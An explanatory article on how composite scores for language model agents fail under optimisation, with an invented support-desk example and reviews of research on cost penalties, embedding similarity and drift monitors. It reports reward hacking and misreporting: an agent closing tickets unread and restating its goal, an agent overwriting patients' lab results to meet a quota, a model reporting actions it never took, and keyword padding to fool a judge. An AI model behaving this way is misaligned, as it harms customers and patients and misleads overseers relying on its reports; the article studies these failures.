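# Composite scores as goals for language model agents, and how they fail when optimised

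## What a composite score is and how it acts on an agent

A composite score combines several measurements of an agent's behaviour into one number. For a language model agent, the measurements might be how much computing it used, how closely its output matches the goal it was given, and how evenly it served several objectives. Developers use these scores to train agents, choose among their outputs and monitor them. They hope a higher score means behaviour closer to what they want. Whether it does depends on what each measurement captures and how strongly the score is optimised, because a score that describes behaviour well can stop doing so once the behaviour adapts to it.

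A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, and the program carries it out with a tool, such as one that queries a database or messages a customer, then adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing again. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) says that such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Each run leaves a long record, which can differ from what actually happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents by the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes this record, or transcript, from the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

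The true objective is what the designer actually wants. Designers can rarely write it down in full or measure it the thousands of times that training requires, so they measure a proxy instead. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual reasons: true human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and properties such as truthfulness have no simple algorithmic definition. Every proxy therefore loses information, and behaviours of very different worth can get the same score. Their example is a flawed checker that cannot tell a valid proof from a fabricated one. A proxy can also resolve ambiguity. Two engineers who read the same specification may disagree about what the agent should do in an awkward case, and, as Anthropic points out, writing an explicit test forces them to settle it.

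### The general form

With one term for each of the three kinds of measurement, a composite score looks like this:

S = w_G·G − w_C·C + w_B·B

G is the goal-similarity term, which rises as the agent's output resembles a stated goal or reference. C is the cost term, which rises with the tokens, time or money the agent uses, so the formula subtracts it. B is the balance term, which rewards even progress across objectives. All three lie between 0 and 1, as do the weights w_G, w_C and w_B, which set how much of one term offsets a change in another. If w_G is 0.5 and w_C is 0.3, an agent that uses another tenth of its budget lowers its score by 0.03, and G must rise by 0.06 to make up for it.

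Published composites share this general form, though none matches it exactly. The CLEAR score, which Mehta proposed in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), is a weighted sum of cost, latency (how long the agent takes), efficacy, assurance and reliability. The weights add up to 1 and default to 0.2 each. Composites also serve as training signals. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trains an agent on whether it solved the task, with penalties for money spent and time taken, and weights that reflect a user's preferences. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) adds a judge's safety rating to a score for correct formatting and subtracts a penalty when a turn exceeds 400 tokens. *COLLATOR* (2026) trains a model to direct other models, using a reward that combines task success with a bonus for using few tokens and a penalty for elaborate structure.

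A single number is most clearly useful when agents differ in several ways at once. Among the agents that *Beyond Accuracy* compares, one reaches 74.1% efficacy at a cost of $5.12 and another reaches 68.7% at $0.31. Accuracy alone puts the expensive agent first. Whether 5.4 points are worth sixteen times the price depends on the buyer's priorities, which a composite score expresses as weights. There is some evidence that such a score can match expert opinion. *AgentStripes* (2026), which proposes a maturity model for AI agents, reports that the CLEAR composite correlated at 0.83 with the readiness ratings of 15 people who deploy agents in companies, against 0.41 for accuracy alone. However, fifteen raters is a small panel, and their opinions about readiness are a proxy for how an agent will perform in service.

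### A support desk with three queues

Consider an invented case, with invented figures. A company puts an agent on its support desk, where customers' tickets arrive in three queues, and tells it to resolve the tickets fairly across all three. When the agent stops, it writes a closing report. The designer scores each run as follows:

- G is the similarity of the closing report to the text of the goal.
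- C is the number of tokens used, divided by the token budget. Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write.
- B is 1 minus the gap between the highest and the lowest share of tickets marked closed in any queue.

The weights are 0.5 for G, 0.3 for C and 0.2 for B. Four ways of behaving then score like this:

| Behaviour | G | C | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full work: reads and handles tickets in all three queues | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 − 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.36 |
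| One queue only: works on one queue and ignores the others | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 − 0.075 + 0.04 = 0.265 |
| Idle: does nothing beyond a token report | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 − 0 + 0.20 = 0.25 |
| Empty closure: closes every ticket unread and restates the goal as its report | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.475 − 0.015 + 0.20 = 0.66 |

The top three rows come out in the order the designer would choose, although the idle agent trails the one-queue agent by only 0.015. The idle agent's balance is perfect only because it closes no tickets, so the shares are all zero, with no gap between them. The serious problem is empty closure, in the bottom row. It scores 0.66 out of a possible 0.70, yet it is arguably the worst of the four for customers, who are told that the company has dealt with a problem nobody has looked at. It also beats full work on every term, so no choice of positive weights would put full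 work ahead.

The reason is that nothing in the formula measures whether the customer's problem was solved. G is based on a report that the agent writes, and B on a status that the agent sets. C measures effort, and closing a ticket without solving the problem takes hardly any. Anthropic sketches a test for a similar refund task that checks both whether the ticket is resolved and whether the refund has gone through. Checking only the ticket's status would have the same weakness as B, since an agent can change the status without doing the work. A refund record is harder to produce by accident or by shortcut.

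*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real counterpart to empty closure. In the experiment, an automatic optimiser was rewriting a model's prompt, and a language model judge assessed the reasons the prompted model gave for its answers. The judge relied heavily on certain keywords, so the optimiser made the model wrap every reason in boilerplate full of them. The metric went up, though the added text meant nothing.

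### Four uses of a score

A score affects an agent only through the procedure that uses it, so the same formula can have a strong effect in one procedure and almost none in another.

**Training.** Here the score changes the model itself. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which in a language model is the probability that it gives to each possible output. Reinforcement learning changes this policy by trial and score. The model makes N attempts y at a task x, each attempt i receives a score r_i, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters θ, the internal numbers that people also call its weights. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, set out the basic rule, known as REINFORCE:

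θ ← θ + (η/N) · Σ (r_i − b) · ∇ log π(y_i | x)

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes attempt i more likely. The program moves the parameters in that direction if the attempt scored above the baseline b, usually the average score, and in the opposite direction if it scored below. The step size η sets how far they move. Suppose a batch contains each of the four support-desk behaviours once. Their average score is 0.384. Empty closure scored 0.276 above that, so the program makes it more likely. Full work scored 0.024 below, so the program makes it less likely, as it does idleness. Full work fell below the average only because empty closure, a worse behaviour, scored higher.

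The rule uses differences between scores, so a term on which all attempts score the same contributes nothing to training. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Beyond Execution* when they trained a code-writing model with ten attempts per task. The reward for correct formatting soon rose close to 1, while the reward for passing the tests stayed near zero because almost no attempt passed. A composite of the two would have risen quickly with hardly any gain in working code.

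**Selection.** A developer can use the score to choose among a model's outputs without changing the model. In best-of-n sampling, the program generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The same procedure can choose among prompts or whole versions of an agent. Selection changes what reaches the user and can make rare behaviour common. Suppose the support agent resorts to empty closure in one run out of twenty, and the developer tries sixteen runs on a copy of the desk and keeps the best. The chance that at least one of them is an empty closure is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. Given the scores above, an empty closure would then be selected. Selection can also favour a candidate that scored well by luck. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that searches for better prompts. When it measured its best candidate a second time on one task, the score was 4.2 points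 lower. In another case, the agent passed over the prompt with the best validation score and chose one it had not validated, based on what it had learned during the search. That prompt got 52.0% on the final test of 150 examples, against 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. This is one comparison on a small test, so the margin may be partly noise.

**Text that the agent reads.** A score can also enter the prompt, as a target to reach or as feedback on earlier attempts. It can then change the model's outputs without changing its parameters. Kaneko and Baldwin had a model produce eight outputs, put the outputs and their scores into its prompt, and measured how much the probability of each output changed. Across five models and four tasks, the rank correlation between an output's score and the change in its probability was between 0.44 and 0.74. It fell to about zero when they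 shuffled the scores among the same outputs, which is good evidence that the models were responding to the scores and not just to the better answers. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model writes an essay, another returns comments and a score, and the first uses both to revise the essay. People rate the same essays by the same criteria, which shows whether the score and the human ratings diverge.

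Giving an agent a target can lead it to do things its instructions forbid. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 40 scenarios, each with rules to follow and a performance figure to reach. In one scenario, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 in the database qualify. One model labelled another 25 patients as data-entry errors and overwrote their laboratory results. The targets did not affect all models alike. Across 12 models, the share of runs with deliberate violations, by the median verdict of a panel of AI judges, ranged from none in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for the most affected model. The prompt demanded the result in half of the runs and only mentioned what a good figure would mean in the other half, where the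 most affected model still broke its rules 56.4% of the time.

**Monitoring.** Finally, people can look at the score themselves. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026), which is unrelated to Mehta's formula, uses a language model to grade records of an agent's runs at several levels of detail. The model writes a short justification before each grade, and developers can filter the results to find what went wrong. Anthropic recommends tracking token use, cost per task and error rates on a fixed set of tasks, and rerunning tests that an agent already passes to catch drift. Monitoring puts the least pressure on behaviour because no program acts on the score. There is still some pressure, because a team that rewrites its prompts each week until the score improves is doing selection by hand, though more slowly.

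### Goodhart's law

The worry common to all four uses is older than language models and comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks wanted a manageable way to control inflation, so they targeted measures of the money supply. Each country picked the measure that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recounts the episode in *Goodhart's law*, a 2015 entry for an encyclopedia of central banking. The oil shock and other upheavals explained some of the damage, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

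Goodhart meant his law as a throwaway line and based it on only limited observations. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin recast it in 1996 as a law about measures in general, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made it popular a year later. Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*, is the source of the familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is blunter than the original, which described only a tendency. In *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue that the law applies especially strongly to machine learning, because a standard textbook definition of learning is improvement on a performance measure.

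Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, apply a version of Goodhart's argument to machine-learning scores. They imagine a statistician who fits a weighted sum to honest past data, as a lender might to predict who will repay, and then publishes the formula. People can now alter their inputs at a cost. Altering an input with weight β by an amount a adds β·a to a person's score and costs them (c/2)·a². Their best choice is a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c without making them any more likely to repay. People therefore manipulate an input more when it has a larger weight or a lower c.

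In this simple case of the model, every applicant inflates the score by the same amount, so a statistician who knows the costs can subtract that amount and recover the prediction that an uninflated score would give. To make the same correction, the designer of an agent would need to know in advance which manipulations are open to the agent and what each one costs it, which seems hard for a system that writes its own reports and chooses its own actions. On the support desk, manipulation also uses fewer tokens than the work itself. Restating the goal and closing every ticket uses a twentieth of the token budget, full work uses twelve times as much, and the cost term adds the saving to the score.

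## What cost terms count and leave out

The token count is the most accurate number in the support desk's score, because the program that runs the agent counts the tokens itself and does not rely on what the agent reports. Most cost terms share this advantage. The usual ones are:

- Response length: the number of tokens the model writes, often divided by the maximum allowed.
- Steps and tool calls: the turns of the agent's loop, and the requests it sends to tools. One step can contain several calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) therefore sets its budget in calls, so that an agent that rightly makes three calls at once does not appear to have made two too many.
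- Latency: the time from the request to the final answer. Calls that wait for one another take longer than the same calls made side by side.
- Money: tokens read and tokens written, each multiplied by its price, plus whatever the tools charge.
- Energy: the power the hardware draws, added up over the time it runs.

Energy is the hardest of these to measure. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) measures energy use from just before the first model call until the final answer, then subtracts what the machine would have used if idle. The result still depends on which hardware the meter covers. On a machine where the model ran in a separate server process, the agent's own process accounted for only 4.7 to 6.1% of the energy.

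None of these numbers depends on whether the work got done, so an agent can minimise them by doing nothing, like the idle support agent. A cost term can also fall while an agent keeps failing. *AT-AT* (2026) describes a system that uses records of an agent's runs to rewrite the descriptions of its tools. For one set of tools, the rewriting cut calls from 121 to 86 and errors from 73 to 37, and made the sessions cheaper. The agent completed no held-out task with either version, but its average task reward rose because more of its calls ran without errors.

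Few tool calls or short reasoning can be a symptom of failure. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026), the simpler agents made fewer calls, typically because they could not sustain the long chain of steps that a complex query needs. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recommender model that produces search queries, describes a similar ambiguity in reasoning length. Short reasoning may mean the user's intent was obvious, or the model may have guessed a popular query without using the input. Long reasoning may be repetitive or may contain an inference that the answer needs.

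### Cost per success

One remedy is to divide the cost by the number of successes. Panigrahy and colleagues do this for energy. If N goals use a total energy E, they define three figures:

- energy per submitted goal = E / N
- energy per completed goal = E / N_c
- energy per successful goal = E / N_s

N_c counts the goals for which the agent returned an answer, and N_s counts those for which the answer passed a check. The energy term E includes failed attempts. On one logic problem, the agent failed twice and succeeded on its third try, using nearly 490 joules over 21 model calls. The successful attempt used a third of that energy, and the average of 23 joules per call does not show that two attempts failed.

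The study covers 11,621 goals, eight models, three kinds of machine and one remote service. Much of it compares an agent that plans, uses tools and restarts after an error with a single call to the same model. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the agent used 1.84 to 51.21 times as much energy per successful goal, because the single call succeeded often enough without the extra steps. The other four comparisons involved an exact calculation. With Mistral 7B, the single call used 1,188 joules per goal and got 3 of 30 right, or 11,879 joules per success. The agent passed the sum to a calculator, used 400 joules per goal and got 27 right, or 444 joules per success.

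These results follow from a break-even rule. If the agent uses R times as much energy per goal as the single call, it uses less energy per success only when its success rate is more than R times as high. When R is 10, this can happen only if the single call fails on more than 90% of goals.

Dividing by successes can also change which model looks best. Panigrahy and colleagues gave four models the same 30 conversations, each of which required several tool calls:

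| Model | Completed | Successful | Joules per goal | Joules per successful goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 96% | 86% | 983 | 1,145 |
| Granite 8B | 100% | 0% | 1,860 | undefined |
| gpt-oss 20B | 96% | 78% | 2,223 | 2,834 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 100% | 76% | 3,458 | 4,546 |

Granite 8B comes second on energy per goal and on energy per completed goal, although it solved nothing. The researchers checked six of its runs by hand and found that it had either written its tool calls out as text without running them or reported actions it had not taken.

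Cost per success is therefore much more informative than cost, but it needs a test of success, which brings back the problem of measuring the goal. The study checks numerical answers against known ones, but for open-ended text it checks only features such as length, required terms and script, so an inaccurate summary can pass. Panigrahy and colleagues suggest that a live service could use passing tests or a closed ticket as the signal of success. On the invented support desk, counting closed tickets would be disastrous, because closing tickets without resolving them would then have the lowest cost per success of any behaviour.

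Even with a perfect test, the ratio reflects little about the goals that fail. An agent that gives up at once on every hard goal saves energy and keeps its easy successes. The study lists three ways to improve the figure without improving the system: choosing easier goals, stopping early and metering less of the hardware. It recommends publishing the set of goals and the success rate with the energy figure, which would expose the first two.

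### Training with a penalty on length or tool calls

A ratio over many goals is awkward to use as a training signal because each attempt needs its own score. Developers usually subtract a cost from a reward for correctness instead. In the simplest version, r = y − L/L_max, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the length of the response.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) shows what a fixed length penalty does in theory. If accuracy at length L is Acc(L) and the score is Acc(L) − λL, the score is highest where the slope of Acc equals λ, so accuracy is still rising at that point. The model stops reasoning when the next token would add less than λ to its chance of being right. The designer should want this if λ is the real price of a token relative to the real value of a correct answer. But developers tend to choose λ by trial and then apply it to questions of very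 different difficulty and importance.

The simple version can fail even to shorten responses. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, used it to train Qwen3 models on mathematics. In the 4-billion-parameter model, length fell at first while correctness held, but then average length rose, mainly because wrong answers grew longer. The researchers suspect that the penalty, which applied to right and wrong answers alike, had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, making more of its attempts incoherent. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) also points to the penalty on wrong answers, which made training collapse in every configuration it tested, even at a weight of 0.01.

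He and colleagues also studied where length matters by sampling 64 answers to each question from models they had not yet trained. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of its correct answers and fell on either side. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. Their remedy, CARE, splits the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. It rewards brevity only if the shorter half is more accurate, and rewards length if the longer half is.

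Two other experiments make the penalty selective. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise a correct response for any length beyond that of the median correct response. Their method, SWAP, applies most of the penalty to the steps that did least to raise the probability of the right answer. They compare it with L1, an earlier method that trains a model to keep to a length budget. In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) penalise tool calls only in correct answers to questions that the model solves more than a fifth of the time. They also quote results for OTC, which penalises calls regardless of the question's difficulty.

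| Penalty | Test | Accuracy without and with it | Cost without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length budget (L1, in Li and colleagues) | Five mathematics tests | 64.2% → 59.0% | 8,283 → 3,256 tokens |
| Excess length, by step (SWAP, in Li and colleagues) | The same five tests | 64.2% → 66.8% | 8,283 → 4,072 tokens |
| Length, by question (CARE, in He and colleagues) | Four mathematics tests | 54.8% → 57.4% | 7,767 → 6,907 tokens |
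| Tool calls on easier questions (AdaTIR, in Fang and Sun) | GSM8K, school word problems | 91.0% → 92.8% | 0.83 → 0.02 calls |
| The same | AIME 2024, competition problems | 33.8% → 37.1% | 2.02 → 1.45 calls |
| Tool calls on all questions (OTC, in Fang and Sun) | AIME 2025 | 23.3% → 20.0% | 2.3 → 1.1 calls |

The word problems are the clearest case of waste, because the model was calling a tool on most of them and did slightly better when it almost stopped. L1 shows most clearly that a cut can also remove useful work. Its strict version lowered the model's score by only 1.1 points on MATH-500, the easiest of the five tests, but by 8.8 points on AIME 2024, which suggests that the model had been using much of the removed length to solve the harder problems. The OTC result also suggests lost work, but it is much weaker evidence because AIME 2025 has thirty problems and the drop in score is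 equivalent to one problem.

That result would be a large improvement by OTC's own measure of efficiency, tool productivity. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, which introduced OTC, defines tool productivity as correct answers divided by tool calls, a form of success per unit of cost. On AIME 2025 it rose by 80%, because calls fell by about half while correct answers fell by a seventh.

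Some of the penalties also look better in the table than they should. The starting figures for L1 and SWAP come from a model without the extra training, so part of SWAP's gain in accuracy may come from more practice at mathematics. He and colleagues provide a better comparison, since their starting figure comes from a model trained on correctness alone. That training had already cut the average response from 11,078 tokens to 7,767 without a cost term. The choice of comparison can reverse a result. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) introduced a penalty that is heavier on easy questions than on hard ones, and reported half the tokens with no significant loss of performance. When He and colleagues tried this penalty on their smallest model, the model used fewer tokens than before training but 9% more than when trained on correctness alone.

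The weight of a cost term matters as well as its form. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers questions about images and can run code or search the web. A correct answer with T tool calls earned an efficiency reward of 1/(T + 1), and a wrong answer earned none. The first call lowers this reward by 0.5 and the fourth by only 0.05, so the reward mainly discourages using a tool at all. The rate of tool use fell from 98% to 2%. With the efficiency reward weighted at 0.15, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.1% on a set of reasoning questions about scientific charts, and from 88.7% to 91.1% on a visual search test. The researchers attribute these gains to removing needless calls that had added noise. At a weight of 0.20, the scores fell to 51.5% and 87.4%, and the visual search score was lower than it had been without the efficiency reward. Some calls were necessary,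 such as one that enlarged part of a chart whose curves were too small to compare.

Researchers disagree about how much of the damage the penalty itself causes. *DLER* (2025) gives zero reward to any response over a fixed length, which is about the bluntest penalty possible. It attributes earlier versions' loss of accuracy to poor training technique, and reports that with better technique this cut-off matched or beat more elaborate methods for accuracy per token. Poor technique may well explain some of the failures, but designers still have to choose a limit, and one that suits most questions can be too short for a few. For this reason, *Synthesize and Reward* lets an agent whose task needs four calls make six without penalty, which leaves it room to explore.

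### Costs outside the meter

A penalty on one resource can push an agent towards using another that the score does not count. When Panigrahy and colleagues gave Mistral 7B an exact calculation, writing the arithmetic out as text took three times as much energy as using the calculator, and the answer was usually wrong. A penalty on tool calls would have favoured writing it out. With Qwen3 30B, by contrast, using the calculator took more energy per goal than writing the arithmetic out, but only the calculator gave right answers.

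Other costs fall on people. Someone has to check the agent's work, and someone has to repair it when it is wrong. If c_a is what the agent costs per task, c_v the cost of checking, c_r the cost of a repair and p the success rate, the full cost per task is

c_a + c_v + (1 − p)·c_r

The cost term usually contains only c_a. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cheaper support agent saves 10 cents per ticket but lowers the success rate from 90% to 85%. If each failure takes $5 of staff time to fix, staff costs rise by 25 cents per ticket. The company is then 15 cents per ticket worse off, although its cost term has fallen by 10 cents. Even the staff costs leave out customers who give up without complaining.

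Brevity can also make outputs take more work to check. According to the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report*, a fixed length penalty led the model, for a while, to predict queries directly with little visible rationale, which leaves a reviewer with less information for judging the output. Adding c_v and c_r to the score would correct the incentive, but the developer would have to find out which outputs were wrong, which again requires a test of success.

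### Penalties on side effects

An agent can also do damage that doesn't add to its running costs, for instance by deleting a file it had no reason to touch. Side-effect penalties cover such changes without the designer having to list them in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed one called relative reachability, in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. It compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, and penalises the agent for every state that is now harder to reach than it would have been. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact.

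Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) set out in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, asks how well the agent could still pursue other goals:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/Z) · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Q_i is how much of auxiliary goal i the agent could achieve after acting or doing nothing, λ is the weight of the penalty, and Z sets its scale. An action incurs no penalty if it leaves the agent exactly as able to pursue the auxiliary goals as doing nothing would. Because the formula takes absolute differences, it also penalises gains in ability, which discourages the agent from collecting access or resources beyond the task. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people care about, since randomly generated ones were enough in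 small simulated worlds to produce cautious behaviour that still achieved the task.

The main objection to such a penalty is that it measures how much changes, while people care whether the change is good or bad. On the support desk, a refund is hard to undo and moves money that might be useful for other goals. Closing a ticket unread takes one click to reverse. The penalty would probably be larger for the refund, even when the customer is owed it, so it would favour closing tickets unread over resolving them. Doing nothing has a penalty of zero by definition, and it also uses the fewest tokens.

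Defenders can answer that the penalty is meant to prevent disasters and the ordinary reward is meant to get the work done. A designer can also start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does useful work. This is a reasonable way to limit damage, but somebody still has to recognise the useful work. The values Q_i are also hard to obtain for a language model agent that can send emails and run programs. The designer would probably need another model to estimate them, and the penalty would then lose the exactness that makes a token count attractive.

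## What goal-similarity terms compare

In the general form, the goal-similarity term G is meant to show whether the agent did the work, which a cost term cannot show. No program can directly measure how well a paragraph fulfils an instruction, so the usual substitute is to turn both texts into embeddings and compute how close they are.

### Cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds long, which one can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two such arrows:

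cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. As an invented example with three-number embeddings, suppose the goal is (2, 1, 2), the agent's report is (1, 2, 2) and a lunch menu is (−2, 2, 1). All three have length 3. The dot product of the goal and the report is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. For the goal and the menu it is −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so their similarity is 0. Doubling every number in the report's embedding would not change its similarity to the goal, because only direction counts. In theory similarity lies between −1 and 1, but in practice text embeddings give values between 0 and 1, according to *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on automatically grading students' answers.

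Whether the angle between two embeddings means anything depends on how the embeddings were produced. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) analysed simple recommendation models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings. Training determines only that product. For example, two items with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying the first number of every item embedding by 10 and dividing the first number of every user embedding by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the two items become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their similarity rises to 99/101, or about 0.98. Steck and colleagues proved that under one common training objective both scalings are equally good solutions, which makes the similarity between items arbitrary.

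Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the proof but attributes the problem to training rather than to cosine similarity itself. If training keeps every embedding at length 1, this kind of rescaling is impossible, and widely used text-embedding tools train this way. Setting the lengths to 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the directions. Steck and colleagues also suggest training on cosine similarity, so the two papers disagree less than their titles imply.

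### Negation

Good training gives related texts vectors that point in similar directions, but a sentence and its denial are also closely related. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about grant funding. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" produced a similarity of 0.96 with the original. When only one of the two sentences was negative, the similarity was 0.98.

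Other embedding models have the same weakness. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a sentence about polar bears and obesity with a close paraphrase and with a negation. Most of the general-purpose models it tested did not place the paraphrase much nearer to the original than they placed the negation. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) has the example closest to a goal-similarity term. It compared several sentences with a reference answer, and the language model's own answer was the most similar, followed by the negation of the reference. These single examples do not show how often the problem arises, but they show that two sentences can have a high similarity even when one flatly contradicts the other.

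*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains embedding models further on sets of contrasting sentences written by a language model, to make them more sensitive to negation and hedging. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in models that embed images and text together, adding "not" moved a text's embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. The embeddings therefore contained information about negation that a single similarity score did not show, so a separate check for contradiction might work where the similarity score fails.

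In the invented support desk example, an honest report, "I did not resolve the tickets fairly across the three queues", could therefore receive nearly the same G as a claim of success.

### Four comparisons

A better embedding model would fix that report's score, but it would not change what the score compares. The word "similarity" covers at least four comparisons:

- **Output with goal:** the text the agent wrote against the text of its instructions. The support desk's G works like this.
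- **Output with reference:** the text the agent wrote against an answer that someone has already approved.
- **Present with past:** what the agent does now against what it did earlier.
- **Outcome with intended outcome:** the state of the world after the run against the state the designer wanted, such as every customer having the refund they are owed.

Three hard cases separate them. In one, the support agent's report negates the goal. In another, the report merely restates the goal. In the last, the agent finds that a billing fault caused half the tickets, and it repairs the fault and the accounts without answering each ticket in turn. If the text comparisons use cosine similarity, the scores should come out roughly like this:

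| Comparison | Report negates the goal | Report restates the goal | Right result by an unexpected route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with goal | High | Almost perfect | Often low, since the report is about billing |
| Output with reference | Fairly high if the reference uses similar words | Moderate, since the goal lacks the detail of a worked answer | Low if the reference describes the usual route |
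| Present with past | Depends on earlier reports | Depends on earlier reports | Low, since any new method counts as change |
| Outcome with intended outcome | Unaffected by the report | Unaffected by the report | High |

Only comparing outcomes handles all three cases, but it is the hardest comparison to set up, because someone has to describe the intended state and find a way to observe it. It also ignores how the agent reached that state, which some designers care about.

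*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, by Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), shows why that last point matters. They trained a small model to solve school mathematics problems by writing programs in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and logical rules. They rewarded it for correct answers, proper syntax and the right format. With up to 20 tries per problem, the best version reached 89.87% accuracy, but its programs scored only 8.27% for similarity to the reference programs. The model had worked the problems out in ordinary prose and used Prolog only for the last calculation.

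If the designer wants correct answers, that low similarity is a false alarm. But Mellgren and colleagues wanted reasoning that a person could audit, and they call the result reward hacking. For them, the similarity figure detected a failure that comparing answers would have missed. It is still a rough measure of auditability, since it depends partly on variable names, which do not affect a program's logic.

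### Indices of drift from a baseline

Monitoring tools often compare an agent's present behaviour with its past, because this needs no reference answers and no access to outcomes. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built one for a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. Their Goal Drift Index compares each new answer with the model's first:

GDI = 0.38·semantic + 0.29·distributional + 0.21·structural + 0.12·lexical

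The semantic part is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two answers. The distributional part measures how far the group of recent answers has moved from the original group in embedding space. The structural part covers features such as length, number of lines and use of lists, and the lexical part covers how often each word occurs. The process stops if the index goes above 0.44.

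These weights limit how much a change of meaning can raise the index. The similarity of two texts rarely falls below 0, so the semantic part rarely exceeds 0.5 and seldom adds more than 0.19. Even at its theoretical maximum of 1, it would add 0.38, which is not enough to set off the alarm alone. A negation that leaves the similarity at 0.98, as in the sentence about grants, would make the semantic part 0.01 and add only about 0.004. Laying out the same answer differently could add up to 0.21. The embeddings are another weakness. They are averages of a language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text, and the program scales them to length 1 only afterwards. Bouhsine warns against this rescaling for any model whose training did not keep embeddings at that length.

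Sahoo and colleagues tested the system on 189 tasks, divided equally between programming, mathematics and truthful answers to questions. A separate set of checks looked for broken rules:

| Tasks | Mean index | Rule violations | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.320 | 0 | +18.3% |
| Mathematics | 0.330 | 0 | +16.8% |
| Truthfulness | 0.354 | 170 | +3.8% |

More than half of the 170 violations that the rule checks found were fabrications, and another 48 were overconfidence. The mean index in that group was well below the alarm threshold, and only 0.024 above the mean for mathematics, where there were no violations. Individual tasks varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 in each group, so some runs may have crossed the threshold. Still, the averages give little sign that the index can distinguish fabrication from harmless rewording.

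The programming result points to another problem, which is that the index counts corrections as drift, because a model can correct a wrong first answer only by moving away from it. Sahoo and colleagues partly allow for this by also dividing the gain in quality by the drift, but that requires a measure of quality, which the similarity term was meant to supply.

The figures also warrant caution. The weights and threshold come from a small calibration set, which the paper describes as 18 tasks in one place and six in another. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks on which the process settled before the 20-cycle limit: 27.5%, 91.5% and 91.0%. The 27.5% appears beside the count "173 of 189", which is 91.5%, but a caption also implies 27.5% by saying that 72.5% did not settle.

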